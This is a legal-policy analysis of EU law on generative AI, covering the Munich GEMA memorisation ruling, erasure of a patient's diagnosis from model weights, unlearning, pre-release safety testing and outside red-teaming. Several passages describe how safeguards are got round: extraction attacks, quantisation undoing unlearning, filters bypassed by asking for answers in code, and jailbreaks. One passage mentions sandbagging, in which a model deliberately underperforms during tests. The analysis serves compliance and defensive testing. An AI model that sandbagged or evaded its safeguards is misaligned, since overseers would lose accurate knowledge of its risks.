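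According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the song lyrics in dispute, and simple prompts, such as a request for the refrain of a named song, produced them. The lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, so the court concluded that the model's weights fixed them in the sense of EU copyright law. GEMA did not have to identify the data within the model. The court also held that the text and data mining exception covers neither the memorisation of the lyrics nor their reproduction in the chatbot's answers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

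The court ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information, and left the damages for later (TechnoLlama, *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*). It rejected a further complaint about lyrics that ChatGPT had altered, because it did not consider the changes a serious intrusion into anyone's professional life (MME (2026)). A false statement about someone's health would be much more intrusive.

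The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case in 2026 as pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich. That court could refer it to the Court of Justice. The lower court saw no need for a referral because it thought the law was clear, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The same court has since applied its reasoning to melodies in GEMA's case against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs, but the court said that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model, and it accepted a single output per work as proof (Conventus Law). One output would be much weaker evidence for Anna Berg, because a model can guess a common illness far more easily than a whole melody.

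Critics of the Munich ruling make some of Hamburg's points. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* distinguishes the ordinary copies on a developer's disks from the finished model, which is a huge matrix of numbers. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* compares training to reading a text in one country and reciting it in another, which may or may not produce a copy. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* reports that most German and international scholars agree with the Munich court. A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, think memorisation cannot be reproduction because nobody can identify particular works in the parameters.

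The High Court of England and Wales also sided with the developer in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided a week before the Munich ruling. It found that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion had never contained an infringing copy. The IPKat guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* draws on that ruling to criticise the Munich court, and proposes that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. The test is sensible, but GEMA's claim might well meet it, since asking a chatbot for song lyrics is normal use.

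Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to reach a similar position, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it straightforwardly. Lemley has represented AI companies in such cases, though he had no clients when the article came out. He and Cooper call that position unsatisfying as policy. Oddly, the same weights could become a copy of a book once somebody found an easier way to extract it. The EDPB's test has the same weakness because it also depends on the available technology.

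The Court of Justice may not soon settle whether a trained model is itself a copy. In *Like Company v Google*, Advocate General Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" under a heading stating that training involves acts of reproduction, so he treats the finished model as part of the training question. But he advises the Court not to rule on that question. Verfassungsblog (2025) predicted that the Court could leave aside the "tricky question" of whether a model is a copy, and it will if the judges follow Szpunar's advice on admissibility. The Munich appeal will then become the more important case.

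### Whether weights can be a copy and still be anonymous

The same weights can be a copy under copyright law and anonymous under data protection law, because the two laws protect different things. A model that generates only instrumental music could reproduce a melody without revealing anything about anyone. By contrast, the sentence "Anna Berg has multiple sclerosis" is personal data, but copyright does not protect it because it only states a fact.

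The Munich ruling is much harder to reconcile with Hamburg's reasoning. If probability values can fix an entire lyric, they can also fix a person's name next to an illness. Hamburg would have to explain why that combination does not relate to an identifiable person, and its point about tokens does not explain this because it applies equally to lyrics. If the ruling survives the appeal, Hamburg's general claim that models store no personal data will be difficult to defend, though it may still be right about most people who appear once in a very large training set.

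The weights of a general chatbot probably contain both personal data and copies of some works. A provider can buy a licence for the songs, and GEMA has made clear that it wants licence fees. The provider can't buy a licence for Anna Berg's data, so it must make a technical change.

### What the company can change

The quickest remedy is an output filter, a program that checks each answer before the user sees it. The company has to store the name for the filter to work. If the filter blocks the name alone, it also blocks every other Anna Berg, and there are probably hundreds of them. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of the law professor Jonathan Turley and the Australian mayor Brian Hood, both of whom it had earlier falsely accused. Blocking her name only when it appears with the illness would leave the other Anna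 Bergs unaffected, but the blocklist would then record her diagnosis. To avoid storing the diagnosis, the company could block answers that combine her name with the clinic's town and any statement about health. It should use the list only for the filter and restrict access to it.

Research on filters against weapons instructions gives an idea of the error rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computation. A 2026 version refused only 0.05% and added about 1% to the computation. For the example provider, 0.05% would still mean 150,000 wrongly blocked conversations a month. A filter for one name would block far fewer. It would probably stop a curious neighbour, but a determined user could get round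 it, for example by asking for the answer in code. As the EDPB notes, measures on outputs may do nothing against people with direct access to the model.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the information from the weights without training the model again from the start. A common method trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while training it on other text to preserve its abilities. The results so far are poor:

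- Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change.
- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts. The models then recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on other removed facts, which the researchers had not shown them again.
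- Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, compared eight methods on Harry Potter books and news articles. Only one avoided severe privacy leakage, meaning that an outsider could tell from the model's behaviour which texts had been in its training data. The methods often damaged general abilities and coped badly with successive requests.

A provider with 50 million users should expect successive erasure requests. There has been some progress on unlearning. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a new, partly randomised model on the outputs of an unlearned one. On small artificial tasks, this was as robust as retraining without the unwanted data and took 60 to 80% of the computation. That saving is useful when removing a dangerous subject such as bioweapons, but the method is hardly practical for answering a single erasure request.

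Retraining without her data is the only remedy certain to work, and only if the company finds every copy of the article. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At that rate, training a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 8 million chip-hours. That would cost $16 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour and occupy 10,000 chips for about five weeks, before any testing. An authority is unlikely to demand this for one person, but the company will eventually train a new model anyway, and leaving her data out of that one costs almost nothing.

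The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would move the law in the same direction. A provider that could not remove sensitive data without disproportionate effort would have to stop the data from appearing in outputs and reaching third parties. The GDPR has no such rule now, but a company can argue that anonymising data counts as erasing them, which Austria's data protection authority accepted in 2018. For that argument to work, the model would have to pass the EDPB's two tests for Anna Berg's data after unlearning. A filter alone would not be enough if outsiders could obtain the weights.

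The example provider's answer to her could look like this:

| Where her data are | What the company does | When | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live search | Stops fetching the article for questions about her and masks her name in other answers | Within days | The article on the newspaper's website |
| Stored training pages | Deletes her name and diagnosis | By 10 June | A hash of the page |
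| The neighbour's conversation | Masks both, once she no longer needs them as evidence | After she replies | The rest of the conversation |
| Weights, if the tests find the diagnosis | Filters answers now and leaves her out of the next training run | By 10 June; with the next model | Her name on a blocklist, and the old weights until the company deletes them |

The last row is the one an authority could challenge, because the company does not erase the diagnosis from the weights within the deadline. The company must say so in its reply and explain why it cannot erase the diagnosis sooner. Anna Berg can then complain to the authority, which can order further steps, up to deletion of the whole model.

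### What happens to the safety tests

A name filter does not change the model's weights, so the company can still rely on the safety evaluations it finished in February 2027. Unlearning produces a different model, and even a narrow change can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. Their training data were deliberately bad, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to the effects of unlearning one diagnosis, but the company cannot assume that those effects will be small.

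The Code of Practice requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment before release, but not to repeat every test after every edit. The signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks, for instance because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market. Between full assessments, the Code calls for lighter evaluations at points the signatory defines in advance.

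Removing one patient's diagnosis would rarely reach that threshold, but the company needs evidence that it did not in this case. If the original model complies with 1% of dangerous requests and the edited one with 2%, testers need about 2,300 requests per version to detect the difference reliably. Running the requests is easy to automate, but the tests are expensive if experts have to judge each answer, and the company would have to repeat them for the next erasure request.

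It is sensible to collect erasure requests and deal with them together in the next scheduled version of the model, which needs evaluation anyway. The GDPR and the Code then conflict only indirectly, and the company can meet both if the filter protects people in the meantime and the next version arrives within months. If it edits the live model for each request, it will either skip tests or miss deadlines.

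A company that collects requests still has to decide what to do with the replaced weights. Under the Code, evaluations should be reproducible, and an investigator may need the version that a user talked to. If that version ever contained Anna Berg's diagnosis, it still does. Developers often leave the old model available to business customers. Keeping one copy offline for a fixed period, with access only for named staff, is easier to defend. The company should also tell her about that copy.

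## Testing a model with personal, copyrighted or illegal material

To find out whether its model had memorised Anna Berg's diagnosis, the example provider had to question the model about her and compare the answers with the fact she wanted erased. It faces the same problem on a larger scale in February 2027, when it runs its main pre-release tests, because testers cannot recognise a leaked medical record or a copied chapter without the original. Testing whether the model generates illegal images may also produce some.

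### What the AI Act and the Code expect of testers

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, evaluations must follow standardised protocols, and adversarial testing must aim to find and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't list those risks, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice lists four that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

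Signatories must also list other possible risks, considering examples such as privacy, discrimination and child sexual abuse material, and decide which are systemic. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Small models also memorise text and repeat prejudices, so a provider could argue that neither problem is systemic. That argument is fair for prejudice but weaker for memorisation, because larger models memorise more of their training data.

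Most of the pressure to test for leaks, bias and abuse material therefore comes from elsewhere. The GDPR requires the company to prove that it handles personal data properly. Signatories of the Code's copyright chapter promise safeguards against output that infringes copyright. Since December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some systems that can produce abuse material.

Once a risk is on the list, the Code says testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous behaviour as the people who would misuse the model. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test. They get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they also attack the safeguards, for instance by retraining the model. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. If the example provider starts on 1 February 2027, the 20 days end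 on 26 February, the last working day before release.

The results must also hold outside the laboratory, which gives testers a reason to use realistic material. But one of the Code's examples is "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which testers use harmless stand-ins for secrets. Testers can also use stand-ins for personal, copyrighted and illegal material, but how much they miss by doing so varies a lot between tests.

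### Looking for memorised people and books

In an extraction test, the tester tries to recover training data from the model. In the simplest version, the tester gives the model the start of a passage from the training set and checks whether it continues word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) applied this test to GPT-J, a fairly small open model, and found that it had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The share grew with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data and the length of the opening supplied.

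Testers can also let the model write freely and look for matches afterwards. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. Ordinary users would have seen far less, because these outputs came from a deliberate attack.

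Nasr and colleagues did not have OpenAI's training data, so they compared the model's outputs with about nine terabytes of other text, mostly from the web. When they searched the web by hand for a few hundred outputs, they found roughly twice as many copies as the automatic comparison had. A provider that had deleted its training data would undercount copies in the same way.

The rates are much higher for famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) gave open models passages from books and measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct next 50 tokens. For an even chance of reproducing all 50, a model must assign each token a probability of about 98.6% on average. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached that level for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, though the largest models had not memorised most of the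 books in the study.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models that have all since been replaced by newer ones. They recovered almost 96% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The low figure for GPT-4.1 may reflect its refusals more than how much of the book its weights contain. To find out what the weights contain, a provider has to test the model without its safeguards.

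A membership test is meant to show only whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about text they have seen, so the tester compares the model's confidence in that text with its confidence in similar texts from outside the training set. This works badly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that most such tests barely beat guessing. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method, which trains many comparison models on different selections of text. Given one text from the training data and one from outside, it identified the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic settings.

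The example provider knows what it trained on, so membership tests are more useful to Anna Berg than to the company. Still, the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer should test if it claims its model is anonymous. To run such a test, the company has to set aside pages that it collected but did not train on, and these also contain names and copyrighted text.

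How much of the training set a provider keeps for these tests may depend on the cost of scoring it. Scoring a page as Cooper and colleagues did takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, because training also involves working backwards through the model to adjust the weights. If training cost $16 million, scoring all 2 billion pages would cost about $5 million, and scoring a random 0.1% about $5,000.

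If the model reproduced none of the roughly 1,000 sensitive pages in the small sample, the company could be 95% confident that the model reproduces fewer than 0.3% of all the sensitive pages the filter missed. But that could still be nearly 3,000 pages. There is also a 99.9% chance that Anna Berg's page is not in the sample, in which case the test would not show whether the model reproduces it.

Repeated passages leak far more than others, and the company knows from removing duplicates which passages recur. Instead of sampling purely at random, it can score all of those and a random sample of the rest, and finish well before it deletes its mining copies in September 2027. Keeping the entire set for years in case a later version needs the test would be hard to justify, since the company can answer most of the questions with much less material.

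A developer can do part of the testing without the original texts if it adds invented ones before training ends. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues planted invented secrets in training data and measured how readily the model output them. The example provider could plant texts about 10,000 invented patients, some once and some 50 times, and keep those texts as long as it liked, because it wrote them and they describe no real person. Planted texts give a good idea of how repetition leads to leakage, but they don't reproduce the way a real story spreads, with each website rewording it.

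For ordinary personal data, legitimate interest should cover these tests, which protect the people concerned and use data the company already holds. Testing with pages that contain sensitive data is harder to justify, because the AI Act's new permission covers testing for bias but not for leaks. The company therefore has to rely on the reasoning about search engines in *GC and Others*, which the EDPB's draft on scraping applies to accidental collection, not to deliberate testing. Even so, it would be perverse for an authority to punish the test, since nobody can show that a model resists extraction without trying to extract data from it.

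The company can strengthen its case by scoring pages automatically, storing only the scores and page numbers, and letting staff read a page only when the model has leaked it. It does not need a separate data protection impact assessment for the tests, because Article 35 of the GDPR allows one assessment to cover a set of similar operations.

Comparing a model's output with an original is automated analysis, so copyright law's text and data mining exception should cover the copies needed for the comparison. But if the model writes out a whole chapter during a test, it makes a new copy, and the Munich court in the GEMA case held that the exception doesn't cover lyrics reproduced in answers. Testers can avoid this question by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the passage, because the model never writes it out. If the provider suspects that the model has memorised a book the provider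 never deliberately collected, it can buy a copy to test with.

### Testing for bias with ethnicity or health data

Most bias tests need no personal data. A tester writes a question about a job application or a headache, then changes only the person's name or adds an illness. If the answers differ systematically, the model treats the groups differently. A company can produce tens of thousands of such pairs.

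Tests with invented profiles can miss bias that depends on how people write. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared language models' reactions to African American English and Standard American English, using texts from Twitter. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. They described Black people much more favourably when a prompt mentioned race openly, so a test that changed only a stated ethnicity would have missed the problem. Real messages sorted by the writers' ethnicity are special category data even if no writer stated their ethnicity, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data revealing such facts indirectly also count.

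Until July 2026, Article 10(5) of the AI Act contained the permission to use such data in bias tests. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) moves it to a new Article 4a and extends it to "providers and deployers of other AI systems and models". The article doesn't name general-purpose models, but "models" probably refers to them, because they are the only models for which the AI Act sets separate rules. The article doesn't require anyone to run bias tests.

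To rely on Article 4a, the company must first establish that invented or anonymised data won't do. It must also limit reuse of the personal data, pseudonymise them, control and document access, record its reasons for using them, and delete them afterwards. No other party may have access to the data, but the Code requires independent outside evaluators for many risks, and they apparently could not see them. Using a rented cloud server might also be a problem, because the GDPR distinguishes between third parties and processors, which handle data on the company's instructions, but Article 4a uses neither term. For now, the safest course is to run the test on the company's own machines and share only the results.

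In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the data protection authorities (the EDPB and the EDPS) objected that the Commission's original version required the processing to be only "necessary", where the old Article 10(5) had "strictly necessary", and that it applied to almost any AI system. They asked the legislators to restore the stricter wording and to limit the permission to bias that could do serious harm. The final text restores strict necessity and limits the wider permission to bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. That limit is loose, since nearly any bias against an ethnic group affects a fundamental right, so it perhaps meets only half of the authorities' second request.

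Strict necessity is an important condition because such tests need few people. To detect reliably that the chatbot gives good advice to 80% of one group and 75% of another, testers need about 1,100 people in each. The company could look for users with multiple sclerosis in its 300 million stored conversations, but it would have to sort its users by illness. It could instead recruit 2,200 volunteers who explicitly consent, which would cost €44,000 at €20 each. However, volunteers are not typical users, and they know they are taking part in a test. Article 4a is most useful where those differences matter, as with bias that appears only in long, unguarded conversations, or where a group is too small to recruit.

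Article 4a lifts the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, but the company still needs an ordinary legal basis. For real conversations this will usually be legitimate interest, so users can object. The company should carry out an impact assessment, even if the test covers only a few thousand people, because it is using health or ethnicity data in a new way. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority, which has eight weeks to respond and can take six more. To start testing on 1 February 2027, the company would have to consult the authority by 7 December 2026, or by 26 October if the authority took the extra time.

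### Testing for child sexual abuse material

Suppose that the example provider's chatbot can also generate images. A test that got it to produce child sexual abuse material would create a picture that is generally a crime to make or possess. Since 2 December 2026, a new ban has also required the company to be sure that its safeguards against such pictures work. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €700 million, more than the maximum under the GDPR or the DSA. The AI Office enforces the ban for chatbots that run on their maker's own model. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

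The ban, which also covers non-consensual intimate images, applies to a general chatbot if it lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable "without requiring significant technical modification". That last condition makes the standard milder than the Code's, under which testers are expected to try retraining the model. Safeguards mentioned in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material.

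A company would normally show that its safeguards work by attacking them, say, 10,000 times and counting the failures. If the safeguards are meant to block illegal images, each failure would be an illegal image that an employee had deliberately tried to make.

Directive 2011/93 requires every member state to punish people who intentionally and "without right" produce, acquire or possess child sexual abuse material, which it defines to include realistic images of children who do not exist. The words "without right" leave room for national exceptions, for example for police work. The new ban contains the same exception, and a recital extends it to red-teaming that checks whether a system complies with the ban. But the exception applies only where national law already provides a defence. Another recital confirms that the authorities can still prosecute under criminal law.

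INHOPE, a network of 58 hotlines that handle reports of such material, calls the defence "limited". According to its *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), the defence can cover authorised testing of AI systems, but who may authorise a test depends on the country. Germany's criminal code exempts some dealings with such material if they serve only official or professional duties, or a task agreed with a competent authority. A company could argue that its testers have a professional duty, but employees should not have to risk prosecution to find out whether a court would agree.

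Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 on a revised directive that covers AI-generated material and AI systems designed or adapted to produce it. They had not formally adopted it as of early December, and member states will need time after adoption to write it into national law, so it will not help before the release in March.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a more direct solution, an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child protection organisations as authorised testers. Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be compulsory. Authorised testers would know beforehand that they are acting lawfully, whereas someone who relies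 on a defence may have to prove it after an arrest. A serious objection is that every authorised tester is one more place where such images exist and can leak. This is a reason to authorise a few specialised bodies rather than every developer, but without any authorised testing, offenders would be the first to find the gaps in a model's safeguards.

The rule on non-consensual intimate images has no "without right" exception, but it covers only images made without consent, so testers can use pictures of adults who have explicitly consented. These volunteers will rarely be famous. The model's training data may include thousands of photographs of an actress or a politician but none of a volunteer, so the test could miss a weakness that affects the most likely victims.

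For child abuse material, the company has to rely mainly on substitutes:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing refusals with the image generator switched off | Whether the chatbot rejects a request before any image exists | What the generator would have made of the requests that got through |
| Testing the filters on lawful adult content | Whether the filters recognise nudity | Whether they work as well on images of children |
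| Comparing training images with hotlines' hash lists | Whether known abuse images got into the training set | Images that no hotline has seen, and abilities the model gained from other images |
| Having an authorised body measure the output classifier | The share of known illegal images that the classifier blocks | New kinds of images, especially generated ones |
| Having an authorised body test the whole system | Direct evidence of how often the safeguards fail | The details, since the company may receive only counts, and every version released after the test |

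Comparison with hash lists has already helped to find child sexual abuse material in training data. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to more than 5 billion images. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel worked with hashes and child protection bodies, so he did not have to collect the images himself. Such a check requires no exemption from the criminal law. However, photographs of real victims are personal data, so the company should include the check in its impact assessment. Legitimate interest is the natural legal basis for the check.

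Output classifiers, which filter the finished images, are the main safeguard and the hardest to evaluate. The company can measure false alarms itself. If the chatbot makes 20 million images a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it blocks 20,000 harmless pictures and casts suspicion on the people who asked for them. But only someone who may lawfully hold illegal images can measure how many the classifier misses. Without that outside measurement, a company that tunes its classifier to reduce complaints can't tell whether it is letting more illegal images through.

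The ban and the criminal law conflict only indirectly. The ban requires adequate safeguards but does not oblige a company to generate illegal images to prove that they are adequate. The example provider should use the substitutes it can run itself and write to the competent authority in its home country to ask whether anyone there may carry out a direct test. If the answer is no, the provider can show the letter to the AI Office.

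### What research exemptions and sandboxes add

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The same paragraph requires this work to comply with other EU law. Before release, therefore, the AI Act's ban on abuse material does not restrict testers, but criminal law still does.

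The GDPR's research exemption can lift the ban on processing sensitive data, but only where EU or national law provides for the research and sets safeguards. National laws differ, so the same bias study may have a legal basis in one country but not in another. The Commission's proposal for the data part of the Digital Omnibus would define scientific research without excluding work with a commercial interest.

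Copyright law leaves more room for memorisation tests if a university runs them. Research organisations may keep mining copies for longer than companies may, so the example provider could ask a university to copy the relevant pages itself and test the model against them. This arrangement fails if the company has decisive influence over the university and gets preferential access to the results. An independent team that publishes its findings would avoid this problem, though the findings may be unfavourable to the company.

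The European Parliament and Council of the European Union have given member states until 2 August 2027, five months after the example provider's release, to open at least one regulatory sandbox, or supervised test environment. The AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises, including the provider's chatbot, but small and medium-sized companies get priority.

A sandbox would be most useful for the bias test, because the company would learn in advance whether its 2,200 volunteers are enough or whether it may use real conversations. Data protection authorities must take part when a sandbox project involves personal data. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith cannot receive administrative fines under the AI Act. The same applies under data protection law if the data protection authority actively supervised the project and gave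 guidance. The company would still be liable for any damage it caused.

Article 59 also allows sandbox projects to reuse personal data collected for other purposes, but only for systems that serve particular public interests, such as health or transport safety, and only to meet the rules for high-risk systems. A general chatbot would hardly qualify. Real-world testing outside a sandbox is also open only to high-risk systems, and Article 5's prohibitions still apply. A sandbox plan cannot make it lawful to generate abuse images where national criminal law forbids it. Member states that want to allow authorised testing could add a clear defence to their criminal law when they implement the revised directive.

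## Giving outside testers access

The example provider wants to release its model on 1 March 2027, and the staff who test it in February work for the company. Because of this potential conflict of interest, the Code of Practice asks signatories to let outsiders test their models too, before and after release. Other outsiders, such as academics, will test the chatbot without asking the company.

### What signatories promise

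The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. A provider can skip this if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The search could be a public call that stays open for 20 business days. For evaluators to start on 1 February, the example provider would have to open its call by 4 January, or earlier to allow time for contracts. If nobody suitable applies, the provider can go ahead without them, but it must treat the lack of external testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

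Signatories to the Code commit to giving external evaluators adequate access, information and time. Depending on the test, that can include access to the model's raw probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) objects that the Code does not clarify what appropriate access means in practice, and notes that evaluators typically get limited access and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that evaluators may be reluctant to publish unwelcome findings because they need the company's cooperation to see its future models.

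After release, the company must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the one with the fewest safeguards. It publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators and promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, such as suing them or closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. If they come across confidential user data, they may collect only what they need, must not pass it on, and must delete it as soon as the law allows. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

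This promise probably covers only the evaluators the company has chosen, not a doctoral student with an ordinary subscription. Even a chosen evaluator might struggle to enforce the promise in court, because the company makes it under a code that the AI Office supervises. Evaluators should therefore ask for the same promise in their contracts.

The AI Office is still working out who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators, outsiders who get "employee-like access" to a company for an extended period. The open questions listed in the Commission's *Call for participants*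 include the grounds on which a company may redact or delay a report. More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

### Terms of service and computer-crime law

An uninvited tester first has to accept the chatbot's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Rate limits and bot detection also block large-scale testing through a website, according to *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots. Researchers can use the programming interface (API) instead,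 but they may miss features that exist only in the consumer product, such as memory of earlier chats or extra safety filters.

Breaking the terms is usually a matter of contract law, so the company can close the account or claim damages. Under criminal law, Directive 2013/40 obliges member states to punish people who intentionally access an information system "without right" by getting past a security measure, at least when the case is not minor. A tester who types unusual questions into their own account has not obviously done this. Under recital 17, the directive also does not impose criminal liability where a breach of terms of service would be the only basis for prosecution. Opening another user's chat history during a test is much riskier for the tester, and using two test accounts is safer.

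National laws can be stricter than the directive. Whether a model's refusals or output filters count as security measures is also unsettled. If they do, using a prompt that gets round them (a jailbreak) could be illegal access in some countries. Belgium since 2023 and Portugal since late 2025 have protected security researchers who report flaws promptly and take no more data than necessary. In Belgium, researchers also need the national cybersecurity centre's agreement before they publish. These laws are about ordinary security flaws, and a court might not count a model's failure to refuse a request or filter its output as one.

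### Getting past a copyright filter

Directive 2001/29 requires member states to legally protect technical measures that restrict the use of copyrighted works against circumvention. A filter that stops a chatbot from reciting song lyrics might be such a measure, so a researcher who bypasses it to measure memorisation takes a legal risk. The directive probably doesn't cover a filter that hides home addresses, because that filter protects privacy and an address is not a copyrighted work.

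American copyright law has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, but EU law has no equivalent. The directive obliges rightholders to help users benefit from certain exceptions, including one for scientific research, but it does not let researchers break the technical protection without the rightholders' help.

### Personal data in an outsider's hands

If a test brings out personal data, an evaluator that processes the data on the company's instructions is a processor, and Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that limits the evaluator to those instructions. An evaluator that chooses its own methods and keeps its own results is a controller. If the company and the evaluator plan the test together, they may be joint controllers, in which case they must agree who does what.

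Company lawyers may prefer a processor contract because it gives the company the most control, but it fits badly with the Code because an evaluator that can act only on the company's instructions is hardly independent. It is better to make the evaluator the controller for its test records and the company the controller for the model. The Code also forbids the company to store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission, so the company may not find out if the model reveals Anna Berg's diagnosis in one of them. The agreement should therefore require the evaluator to report leaked personal data at once, even if its other findings wait for the final report.

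Many experienced evaluators work in the United States or Britain. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU, and letting someone abroad view the data on a screen counts as a transfer. The Commission has recognised British data protection law as adequate, which permits transfers there. Its recognition of the United States covers only organisations that have certified under a special framework, which non-profits generally cannot join. Transfers to these non-profits need standard contractual clauses instead, and the sender must check whether American law undermines them. Test questions about invented people can be sent abroad without restriction. Sending the weights abroad may be a transfer if they contain personal data, whereas access through an API transfers only what the model outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that American export controls and investment reviews can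 also block access for "countries of concern".

Trade secret law matters mostly for invited evaluators, who may see unreleased versions and internal documents and must agree to protect confidential information. The Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) allows anyone to study and test a product on the market unless a valid contract forbids it, so an uninvited tester again depends on the terms of service. A company would find it hard to claim that home addresses disclosed by its chatbot are its trade secrets. The directive also protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing or illegal activity in the public interest.

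### Whether legal risk deters researchers

The best evidence comes from computer security. In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States who had experienced legal risk, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades.

Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, report that participants had abandoned projects, withheld findings and avoided whole areas of research. Three participants said someone had offered them "life-changing money" for their stockpiles of unreported flaws and their silence, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post on the blog of disclose.io, which campaigns for good-faith security researchers. Participants named contract law as a source of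 risk far more often than anti-hacking laws, because essential research often breaches terms of service.

Park and Thomas chose people who had already faced legal risk, so their study cannot show what share of researchers that risk deters. It may also miss those who gave up before anything happened. An earlier study of 20 security researchers, described in Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, recruited some participants through others and has the same limitation.

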